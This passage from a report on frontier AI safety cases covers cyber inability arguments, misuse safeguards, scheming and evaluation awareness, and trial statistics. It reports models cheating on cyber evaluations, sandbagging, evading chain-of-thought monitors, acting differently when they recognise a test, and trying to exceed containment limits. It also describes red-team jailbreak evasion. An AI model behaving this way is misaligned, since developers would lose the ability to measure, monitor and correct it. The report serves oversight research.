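*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) follows most of this order for one argument, that a model lacks dangerous cyber capability. It is a proof of concept with no test results, and parts of it are out of date, but it goes all the way from a broad claim about risk to a single score. The search for steps that the attacker cannot take alone comes from *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

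### From the condition to a claim

The template's top-level objective is that a model poses no unacceptable risk of any kind. The argument splits this objective by type of harm, such as cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, and develops only the cyber branch. The claim in that branch is that the model, if deployed, poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Splitting the objective adds the assumption that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total.

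A real safety case would also have to specify how the model will be deployed. A developer that offers a model through an online interface can switch it off. If the developer publishes the model's files, other people will copy them and the developer can't switch those copies off, so the argument has to hold for threats that appear long after release.

The top claim leaves "unacceptable" undefined. Goemans and colleagues chose a threshold in words because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably, and a number would have suggested more rigour than the method has. They also leave out the model's benefits, assuming that whoever decides how much risk is acceptable has already weighed them. The top claim is therefore as vague as the law or policy it comes from. The argument becomes precise only near the bottom, where a test score stands in for "unacceptable", so whoever picks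 that score in practice decides how much risk to accept.

### Known attacks and new ones

The template divides cyber risk into conventional attacks, which use techniques people already understand, and novel attacks, which would use AI in ways nobody has seen. A developer can list conventional attacks and test for them, but it cannot do this for attacks nobody has thought of. The claim about novel attacks therefore relies on three other kinds of evidence: monitoring of the model's use and the wider threat landscape, a protocol for revising the safety case if something new turns up, and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline.

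Feakins and colleagues criticise this claim for resting directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. All three kinds of evidence could be sound and a novel attack could still do enormous damage. The missing argument would have to include a claim about how quickly such an attack could cause unacceptable harm, and another that the developer would detect it and shut off access before then. A written protocol doesn't supply the evidence those claims need, such as timed drills.

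Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters that apply at this point but answer neither. Harm may spread faster than monitoring can detect it, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product from the market. Because monitoring and withdrawal are protective measures, this branch of an inability argument is a small safeguards argument, and a developer would have to support it as one.

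### Actor, route and target

For conventional attacks, the template builds each threat model from an actor, a route and a target. In the worked example, the AI model helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit software vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. A technical non-expert is someone like a data analyst, with little or no knowledge of security, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The next tier up, the "cybersecurity apprentice", has the same budget but one to three years of professional experience. Uplift means that an actor performs at the level of a higher tier with the model's help, so the claim to test is that the model cannot help a technical non-expert perform like an apprentice.

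The paper defines seven tiers of actor, ending with states that can spend up to $1 billion and several years on an operation. Combining these tiers with the paper's three example routes and three kinds of target gives 63 threat models, too many to test one by one. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask developers to test at least the "easiest" ones, meaning those that need the least sophisticated capabilities. They reason that if a model cannot help with simple attacks, it probably cannot help with difficult ones. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the summary that accompanied the paper, goes a little further and says that only the easiest threat models need attention.

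This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that tasks harder for people are harder for models. AISI has since acknowledged, in a post about its own tests, that AI struggles with some tasks people do quickly and can easily complete some that people find hard. A model might fail to guide a beginner through a simple intrusion but be good at finding flaws in large amounts of code, a skill that would be most useful to an expert.

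The definition of uplift adds to the problem because no tier is higher than a well-resourced state, so by definition a model cannot uplift one, however much time it saves the state's hackers. The definition also doesn't cover an actor who stays in the same tier but carries out many more attacks, which Goemans and colleagues name as a subject for further research. Some methods of attack are also secret for national security reasons, so a developer may need its government's help to learn that its list is incomplete.

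### What the attacker lacks

A threat model describes a whole attack, and many parts of it may already be easy without AI. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to list the steps in the attack (the "kill chain") and identify those where an attacker would need AI or gain a significant advantage from it. The template has no separate place for this analysis between the threat model and the tests.

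Suppose the data analyst can already find poorly maintained servers with a free scanning tool, but doesn't know how to turn a flaw in one of them into a working break-in. The developer then needs to know whether the model can do that step. Testing whether the model can scan for servers would reveal almost nothing about the added risk.

The forum calls tests of such steps bottleneck assessments and lists five abilities to assess: planning an attack, discovering a "zero-day" exploit (one for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about), developing complex malware, gaining greater privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. For each ability, the developer assesses whether the model does significantly better than other available resources. A table of model scores isn't enough for this, because the developer also needs results from a comparison group working with,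 say, a search engine.

Companies can look for bottlenecks in reports on real intrusions, in past attacks such as NotPetya, or in workshops with security specialists. The resulting list will go out of date quickly, because once a model can carry out most of the attack chain by itself, the steps that held back a human attacker may no longer be the bottlenecks.

### Proxy tasks and the score that refutes the claim

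Testers cannot let a model attack a power station, so the template uses capture-the-flag challenges. The solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. Software can grade the attempt by checking whether the solver retrieved the flag. One suite of challenges covers exploiting vulnerabilities, and the other covers finding them, from well-known flaws with a short description to complex ones that existing tools would miss.

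Each suite has thresholds for the different tiers of actor. Suppose that apprentices with only an internet search solve 40% of the vulnerability-finding suite, and technical non-experts solve 15%. The developer can write down in advance that a score above 40% refutes the claim. Without that written threshold, somebody who saw the model score 45% could decide that the challenges were too easy instead of accepting that the claim had failed.

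The combination of scores needs the same treatment. According to the paper, the tasks are adequate if a model's failure to pass the threshold "in either task suite" means that the threat model is of no concern. The quoted phrase could require the model to stay below the threshold in both suites or in at least one. A model that finds flaws but cannot exploit them would refute the claim on the first reading but not on the second.

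Setting a threshold based on human performance requires measuring how well people do. Goemans and colleagues prefer experiments in which non-experts and apprentices attempt the same challenges as the model, though volunteers may lack the motivation of real attackers and face different practical limits. Expert estimates are a cheaper substitute. They also name two defeaters for this part of the argument. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly on, and testing skills separately may not show what the model could do by combining them. Outside validation of the tasks would help with the first problem, and the second calls for a longer test that requires several skills in sequence.

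### Test settings and elicitation

The same challenges can give different results in different settings. In a human uplift experiment, people attempt the tasks with or without the model, which measures how much it helps someone who types questions into a chat window. In a fully automated test, the model works alone as an agent, using tools. The template includes automated tests because a person with some technical skill could build such an agent, and the agent might do better than the same person would by asking the model for advice. In a third setting, a human overseer adds prompts or adjusts the agent's software to find out how little help the model needs to succeed.

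The scores also need support. The template calls for an independent review to rule out errors in running or interpreting the tests. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A reviewer has to read records of what the model did, since it may have captured a flag without using the skill the task was meant to measure.

An inability argument is more vulnerable to the opposite error, a score that is too low. Goemans and colleagues match the required elicitation effort to the attacker in the threat model. If the attacker is a novice, moderate effort may be enough. If the attacker is a state, testers should use the best available prompts, tools and agent software, and fine-tune the model on examples of the task. They should keep revising this setup on a separate set of practice tasks until the model no longer fails for avoidable reasons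 and further work brings diminishing returns. A reviewer can check whether testers met these conditions for stopping, but M's log of prompts offers no such check because it ended when the allotted two days ran out.

Even so, a state may have a private database of vulnerabilities to train the model on, and developers of better agent software may not share it. The paper proposes a conservative threshold, far enough below the danger level that the model could improve somewhat after release without reaching it.

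A model could also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning offers some protection because it tends to bring out abilities the model hasn't shown, but it can fail if the worked examples are poor or don't suit the model. In 2024, the authors thought it very unlikely that models of the time were capable of such deception. A developer would have to judge this again for its own model.

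### The assumptions that hold it together

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and a justification for each, which outside experts would review. If the justification is inadequate, development should stop. Three of the listed assumptions concern existing models, and each corresponds to a link in the cyber template's argument.

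The first is that the threat models are complete. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a developer might be able to justify this for misuse if its experts can find every route that a malicious person could. That is hard to show when the person may work for a state, and harder still for a model acting on its own, which may notice routes that people don't. The template's list is complete only because it counts every attack that isn't conventional as "novel", and no argument supports its claim about novel attacks.

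The second is that the proxy tasks are valid, and the two papers set different standards for this. Goemans and colleagues want tasks on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart want success on the proxy task to be necessary for success at the dangerous one. The stricter standard is the right one for an inability argument, which uses a model's failure on the proxy to conclude that it cannot do the real task. Even if the correlation is strong, a model could fail the proxy tasks and still succeed in an attack. For example, if the data analyst can get in with a stolen password, a model that is bad at finding software flaws might still help with the rest of the attack. The template deals with this by treating phishing and other routes as separate threat models, so the validity of its proxies depends on whether its list of threat models is complete.

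The third assumption is that the tests adequately elicit the model's capabilities. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think a developer could justify this assumption by giving its testers an advantage over the public. Testers would get a version of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it, while customers would get only monitored access. For a model acting autonomously, testers would need to get close to the limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to show that testers have done so.

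The template already declares some of its assumptions, including three claims it leaves without evidence: that conventional and novel attacks together cover every possible attack (which is true by definition), that the choice of tasks and thresholds covers everything relevant about the proxies, and that sandbagging and ordinary lack of effort are the only important reasons for a low score. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would also require developers to justify their assumptions, and to halt if they could not. That rule might well have halted every frontier developer in 2024, since they say nobody could adequately justify many of the assumptions. A regulator could require developers to declare their assumptions without requiring them to halt, and a reviewer would still gain a list of places to look for missing evidence.

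### The simulated network attack of 2026

When AISI introduced the template, it warned that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's results approach the thresholds. Within eighteen months, the strongest models were well past the thresholds in the worked example.

The most relevant evidence comes from a simulated corporate network that AISI calls "The Last Ones". *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack is a chain of 32 steps in which the model has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The task therefore tests whether a model can combine its skills over a long operation, which the capture-the-flag suites do not test.

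In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack. It finished all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

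In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, although Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 2 of 10 from AISI's earlier test. The difference shows how coarse a measure ten attempts are. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were coming close to completing the full simulation, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

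The template's claim was that a model could not raise a data analyst to apprentice level, meaning that of someone with one to three years' experience. If a model can take over a small network by itself, the analyst has little to do except give the instruction. AISI's challenges are not the test suites that the template describes, but a model that solves most expert-level tasks is very unlikely to score below apprentice level on those suites. The claim therefore fails for the strongest models of 2026, even under the easiest threat model, where the argument was supposed to be safest.

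The results don't show that these models could bring down a power grid. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The template's example concerns critical infrastructure, which is supposed to be better protected than the simulated network. But a developer making an inability argument has to show that the model would fail against that infrastructure, and these tests don't show that.

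Failing a test can be weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. In April, Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which is an attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned against treating this as evidence that infrastructure was out of reach, because the model got stuck in the office network before the test could measure its skill with industrial equipment. In May, the newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. A safety case that relied on the April failure would have been out of date in about a month, even though no new model had been released.

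Elicitation was also incomplete. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) for each attempt on the network, and performance was still improving at that point. On its shorter tasks, AISI capped models at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, which it acknowledges understates what they can do. Even under that cap, Mythos Preview completed every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which AISI estimates would take an expert more than eight hours. The tasks had become too easy to reveal the model's limit, which a developer has to show in an inability argument.

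The pace also matters for developers who hope to catch dangerous capabilities early. Barnett and Thiergart list further assumptions this requires, including that warning signs appear early enough for testers to notice them before the danger arises. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, between tests six months apart. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend.

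Weaker models may still qualify for an inability argument. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall them or rely on monitoring their use and so has little else to argue from. Developers will not be able to use this argument for long, however. In July, AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to The Decoder, one of them, GLM-5.2, was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.5 on the network simulation. When a model falls short on the simulation, the result does not show whether it lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. The difference matters because somebody could later fix the planning with better agent software.

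### The industry's version

The Frontier Model Forum published its report in February 2026, two months before the first complete network attack. The report describes two thresholds on which its members' policies largely agree. The first is significant help for people with little expertise, which is the subject of the 2024 template. The second is an attack that an AI system carries out from start to finish without human involvement. Goemans and colleagues had called this capability speculative and left it to future research. A developer that followed the template closely could therefore omit a threat model that the industry now treats as central.

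The companies also set higher thresholds than the template does. OpenAI's High threshold refers to automated operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and Meta's refers to a corporate network protected according to best practice. Completing an attack on an undefended simulation would not necessarily meet either threshold, but it does refute the template's claim about apprentices. The same test results can therefore support one company's claim that its model is below its threshold and refute an inability claim written for the template, because the two differ on how much harm to tolerate rather than on what the model can do. (OpenAI has since placed GPT-6 Astra in its top category, Critical.)

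The forum's advice on threat models is more practical than the template's, but its advice on test results is less demanding. The forum thinks a company should judge whether a model has crossed a threshold from several evaluations together, and it concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. It also lets each developer decide what counts as "significant" help. Combining evaluations may be realistic, since a single score rarely settles the matter, but a company that weighs everything together afterwards has not said in advance what would prove it wrong. It could still use several evaluations and write down beforehand, for each one, the result that would count against the claim.

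### The list of gaps

The table applies the last two steps of the procedure to a developer that wants to offer a model as capable as Mythos Preview through an online interface. The developer's only evidence is AISI's results from April and May 2026. For most of the claims, the developer could collect the missing evidence. More testing is unlikely to support the claim about apprentices, because the existing evidence contradicts it. The developer would have to drop that claim and base its argument on its protections instead, which need their own tests.

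| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence held | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat models cover every serious route to harm | Reasons for the selection, and a review by people who know of secret attack methods | None | No support, including for expert attackers, larger numbers of attacks and autonomous attacks |
| The developer would stop a novel attack before it caused unacceptable harm | Measured times for detection and shutdown, and an argument that they are short enough | None | No support and no argument |
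| A model that fails the proxy tasks could not help this attacker | Evidence that the attack requires the skills tested; scores of non-experts and apprentices on the same tasks | Experts' completion times for over a third of the shorter tasks | Nothing shows that the skills are necessary or how less skilled people would score |
| The model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level | Scores below the apprentice threshold in every relevant setting | 73% on expert-level tasks; complete network attacks in 3 and later 6 of 10 attempts | The evidence contradicts the claim |
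| The testers drew out the best performance this attacker could get | Tools and budget to match the attacker's, and scores that have stopped rising | Up to 100 million tokens per network attack, with scores still rising | The model's limit is unknown |
| The model cannot break into well-defended systems | Repeated failure against active defenders, with adequate elicitation | None, since the simulations have no defenders | No support |

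## Which tests are needed once a model has the dangerous capability?

A developer that no longer claims its model lacks the dangerous capability still needs capability tests, because they show how much harm the model could do if its protections failed. These tests can't show that the protections work, so the developer also needs people to attack the protections and record how far they get. If the model can carry out long tasks by itself, the developer also needs evidence about what it does when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

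The threat model determines which evidence matters most. If M only answers questions from the public, the main danger is a malicious user, so the developer should concentrate on the protections. A coding agent with access to its developer's own servers could do damage without a malicious user, so its behaviour matters too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raises both concerns. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions caused by misuse or by misalignment, a mismatch between the model's aims and its developer's.

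### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safeguards argument for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise expected harm above a threshold, such as a number of deaths per year. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and screens inputs and outputs with classifiers, which are models that flag dangerous content. It also checks users' identities, bans repeat offenders, pays for reports of weaknesses and patches those weaknesses daily.

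To test the safeguards, specialists write a set of harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Red team members try to get useful answers, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as good as the unprotected assistant's). For each tester, the developer then plots requests fulfilled against time spent on evasion. Real bans would interrupt the testers, so the developer lets them continue and adds the time they would have needed to regain access after a ban. A separate team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks.

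M's test report has no such curve. Its testers found one way around the refusals, but the report doesn't record how long that took or how many requests it worked on. The 97% refusal rate can't replace the curve, because a determined user who is refused will try again.

The developer then has to judge whether the effort would deter anyone. Specialists can probably settle this by inspection if evasion takes far longer than the assistant's answers would save. For less clear cases, Clymer and colleagues propose an "uplift model", a calculation that converts the curves into expected harm per year. It has three kinds of input:

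- Specialists estimate how many attempts happen each year (a), how much harm a successful one does (D), how long people persist before giving up, and their chance of success after a given time without the assistant.
- With the help of capability tests, specialists also estimate the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and how many requests a novice would make per week (Q).
- The red team supplies the extra time, E(r), that a user needs to get r requests past the protections.

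The risk in each situation is then:

Risk per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) is the distribution of attempt lengths, so the integral is the average chance of success per attempt. The developer calculates the risk with the protected assistant, subtracts the risk with no assistant, and compares the difference (the uplift) with T.

The calculation uses the red team's result in p(t). Without the protections, a user could make r requests in r/Q weeks. With them, the same user needs r/Q + E(r) weeks to reach the same chance of success. The calculation assumes that the protections delay the answers without making them less useful, and that some people give up before they get enough answers.

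### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Ten novices a year attempt an attack, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. Half the novices give up after 10 weeks and half after 20, and their chance of success grows in proportion to the time they spend. The red team spent three weeks evading the safeguards for every week's worth of requests. A novice who spends 20 weeks with the protected assistant therefore makes as much progress as one who spends 5 weeks with an unprotected assistant.

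| Situation | Chance of success after 10 weeks | Chance of success after 20 weeks | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.2% | 15 |
| Unprotected assistant | 1% | 2% | 150 |
| Protected assistant | 0.25% | 0.5% | 37.5 |

With the protected assistant, the average chance of success is 0.375%, so the expected number of deaths per year is 10 × 1,000 × 0.00375 = 37.5. Subtracting the 15 deaths expected anyway leaves an uplift of 22.5 deaths per year, compared with 135 for the unprotected assistant. If T were 25, the developer could release the protected assistant.

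Small errors would reverse that decision. If someone finds a trick that cuts the evasion time from three weeks to one, the risk with the protected assistant doubles to 75 deaths and the uplift rises to 60. If the red team was right about the protections, but the assistant's release leads five more people a year to make an attempt, the risk is 56.25 deaths and the uplift is 41.25. The model published by Clymer and colleagues would not capture this second error, because it uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant.

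### Which inputs are weakest

The red team's curves are the best-supported input because they come from an experiment that others could repeat, though the developer still has to extrapolate from them. The estimates of the number of attempts, the harm from each success and how long people persist have much weaker support. They come from surveys of specialists, and attacks on this scale are so rare that there is little data to check the answers against. The final figure is also proportional to both the number of attempts and the harm from each success, so if the specialists' estimate of attempts is ten times too low, the estimate of uplift will be too.

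Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant. A real attacker might skip the best-guarded requests and look for those answers elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues also warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

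The safety case built around the calculation has a similar weakness. It lists only "Expert assessment" as evidence for several claims, including that the test requests are representative and that the uplift model is conservative. This is acceptable in a published example, but a reviewer of a real case would need the experts' estimates and reasons, and some idea of how far they disagreed.

Protections can also fail after release, when far more people look for weaknesses than any red team could include. The imaginary developer therefore keeps its red team working and commits to correcting a dangerous deployment within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the protections for any request. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold because novices need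 a long time to turn answers into an attack.

That margin disappears when an attack needs only a few requests or a few days, and the paper leaves open how to handle such threats. The argument therefore works better for a slow biological threat than for the cyber threat from a model that can complete a 32-step network attack by itself.

### When the model itself is the threat

One claim in the misuse case is that the model behaves in the tests as it will after release. If it doesn't, the red team's results won't carry over. The evidence offered in 2025 was partly that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, and partly that a model was unlikely to have goals that it could advance by helping novices. If a model acts on its own, the developer needs a much fuller argument.

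Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched one. They define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. A scheming model might deliberately do badly on a cyber test so that its developer underrates the risk. A model that helps with research might tamper with the training data of its successor, which could cause harm before any public release. Balesni and colleagues divide the probability of an unacceptable outcome into three factors:

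P(outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(the outcome follows, if it does)

They expected numerical estimates to be badly calibrated, so the formula mainly serves to sort arguments. The table shows which factor each argument is meant to keep small.

| Argument | Factor it keeps small | Evidence the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming inability | The model can scheme | Failure on tests of strategic reasoning and of awareness of its own situation |
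| Harm inability | The outcome follows | Failure on tests of sabotage and other harms, with no protections in place |
| Harm control | The outcome follows | Failed attempts to subvert the control measures, in tests where the attacker is as capable as the model |
| Alignment via evaluation | The model will scheme | Tests that would catch scheming before release, such as false opportunities to misbehave |
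| Alignment via training | The model will scheme | Grounds for thinking that this training process does not produce scheming models |

In principle, one very small factor is enough. But a model that schemes could corrupt the evidence for several factors by failing capability tests on purpose and behaving well in alignment tests. Harm control is less exposed because testers don't count good behaviour as evidence. They can tell the model to attack the control measures and see whether it succeeds, although they still need it to try as hard as it can.

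Balesni and colleagues gave the two alignment arguments only a supporting role because they considered the science too immature for more. Anthropic now relies on them heavily. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) organises its argument about misalignment into eight claims. One, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, resembles scheming inability. Another is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice and that is pervasive rather than confined to certain contexts. Anthropic supports this second claim with its experience of earlier models and of training processes deliberately designed to cause trouble, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment.

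Protections are a second line of defence in this argument, but not a strong one. Anthropic claims only that something would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if pervasive misalignment existed unnoticed. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that such misalignment is absent, and the models' behaviour in tests is one of the main pieces of evidence for that claim.

### Evaluation awareness

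Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Anthropic looks for this in its automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice.

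*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports such a score in 32% of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. These figures don't mean that a third or more of the results are wrong, since the choice may have been trivial and awareness could make a model behave worse as well as better. But for Mythos 5.2, cheema finds little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on behaviour, so a reader cannot tell how much to discount a good result.

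A developer can measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing the internal signs of that awareness and repeating the tests. Anthropic did this for an older model, Opus 4.6, and found that some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common, as thezvi recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The result covers only one model, but a safety case needs this kind of evidence. The developer could report the rates of misaligned behaviour with and without suppression and base its claim on the worse one.

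Evaluation awareness most weakens the claim that testing would catch scheming before release (alignment via evaluation), and so the alignment assessment in Anthropic's risk report. It also weakens inability arguments, because a model that recognises a test of dangerous capabilities could hold back. Anthropic checked for this in Opus 4.6 by having a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from such tests for underperformance or refusals. It thought a model was unlikely to hold back without ever mentioning it in its written reasoning. thezvi objects that nobody should count on this remaining true.

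### The loss of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Many models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before answering, and another model can monitor this text for signs of bad intent. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes. A 2025 paper that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues helped write called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

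Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than Sol. Astra is also better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, which gives it more scope to leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. The trade outlet Forkast reports that the score for this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. It links the less legible reasoning to Astra's architecture, in which more of the computation is hidden.

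OpenAI also told Astra to evade its monitors. The model could then underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and takes this as a sign that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

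That qualification matters a good deal for alignment claims, because obeying an instruction to evade a monitor doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted. It doesn't help a harm control argument, which has to hold even if the model is trying to subvert the controls. If chain-of-thought monitoring is one of those controls, the developer now has evidence that it can fail. That evidence also weakens inability arguments. Astra's cyber capability isn't in dispute, since OpenAI already places it at the Critical level, but a low test score and a clean monitoring record would no longer be enough to show that Astra lacks a different dangerous capability.

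The evidence on Astra's ordinary behaviour is more favourable. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. A safety case that used this result would have to show how much the flags depended on reading the chain of thought. If they depended on it heavily, some of the reduction could be due to misaligned behaviour being harder to detect rather than less common. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

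### Claude Opus 5.5: both arguments in one document

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, combines a safeguards argument and an inability argument about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

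Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, so the company has to show that its protections will stop novices from getting that help. The card's summary gives two pieces of evidence. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as the earlier models Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and it did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, in extended test conversations about biological weapons.

Using the same safeguards justifies confidence only if they work as well on the new model. Part of any protection is the model's own tendency to refuse, which changes with training. When tested as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. That result isn't specific to biology, but it shows why a safety case would need new red-team curves for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards in place,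 rather than relying only on an earlier model's curves.

For CB-2, Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 lacks the dangerous capability. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic argues that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 could replace scarce experts. The argument therefore depends largely on the finding about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 bases that finding on tests run by people and on automated tasks such as designing RNA sequences.

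Anthropic held that finding "with some uncertainty". When it released Mythos 5 in June, it already considered the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models. A developer that argues only that each model is slightly different from the last could cross the threshold in small steps, unless it also measures how far each model is from the threshold. In its outside review of the Mythos 5.1 finding, MCNAIR points out that the judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive tests run by people, and that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May.

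The safeguards also provide some reassurance about CB-2, but a developer shouldn't count the same evidence twice. The CB-2 threat model concerns a well-resourced team, and red-teaming with a novice's budget and patience is weak evidence of how long such a team would take to bypass them.

The card also includes an argument from behaviour. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It had raised that rating from "very low" in the Mythos 5.1 card because incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on the behavioural audit. Anthropic also broadened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. In a separate containment test, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned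 limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic says every attempt was low in severity and the model reported each one itself.

These are real improvements, but the 85% is relative to models that had concerned Anthropic, and awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 36% of the audit's transcripts. Outside testing does not fill this gap. The non-profit METR (2026) had ten business days of access before release and used five tasks to study whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to assess the model's alignment. Its work therefore bears on Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, but not on the claim that misalignment risk is low.

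## How many tests, and how much confidence, does a claim need?

METR used five tasks to study Opus 5.5, and AISI gave each model ten attempts at its simulated network attack. So few tests can show that a model has a capability, since one genuine success is enough, but they are much weaker evidence that a model lacks one. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all ten about 11% of the time.

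### How many failures in a row

Suppose a developer wants to claim that M succeeds at a harmful task in fewer than 1% of attempts. Call that limit p₀ and M's true success rate p. If the trials are independent, M fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises, so for any model at or above the limit it is at most (1 − p₀)^n. The developer decides how often it is willing to clear such a model by luck, which is the error level a, and runs enough trials that

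(1 − p₀)^n ≤ a

Solving for n gives n ≥ ln a / ln(1 − p₀). For a limit of 1% and an error level of 5%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so M has to fail all 299 of 299 trials. For a limit of 0.1%, it has to fail all 2,995 of 2,995. At the 5% level, dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answers, because ln 0.05 is very close to −3.

If a model fails ten tests out of ten, that rules out only success rates above about 26%. The same reasoning works when a model has some successes. M solved 6 of its 60 laboratory problems, and if those problems are a random sample of the relevant kind, its true success rate could be as high as 19%.

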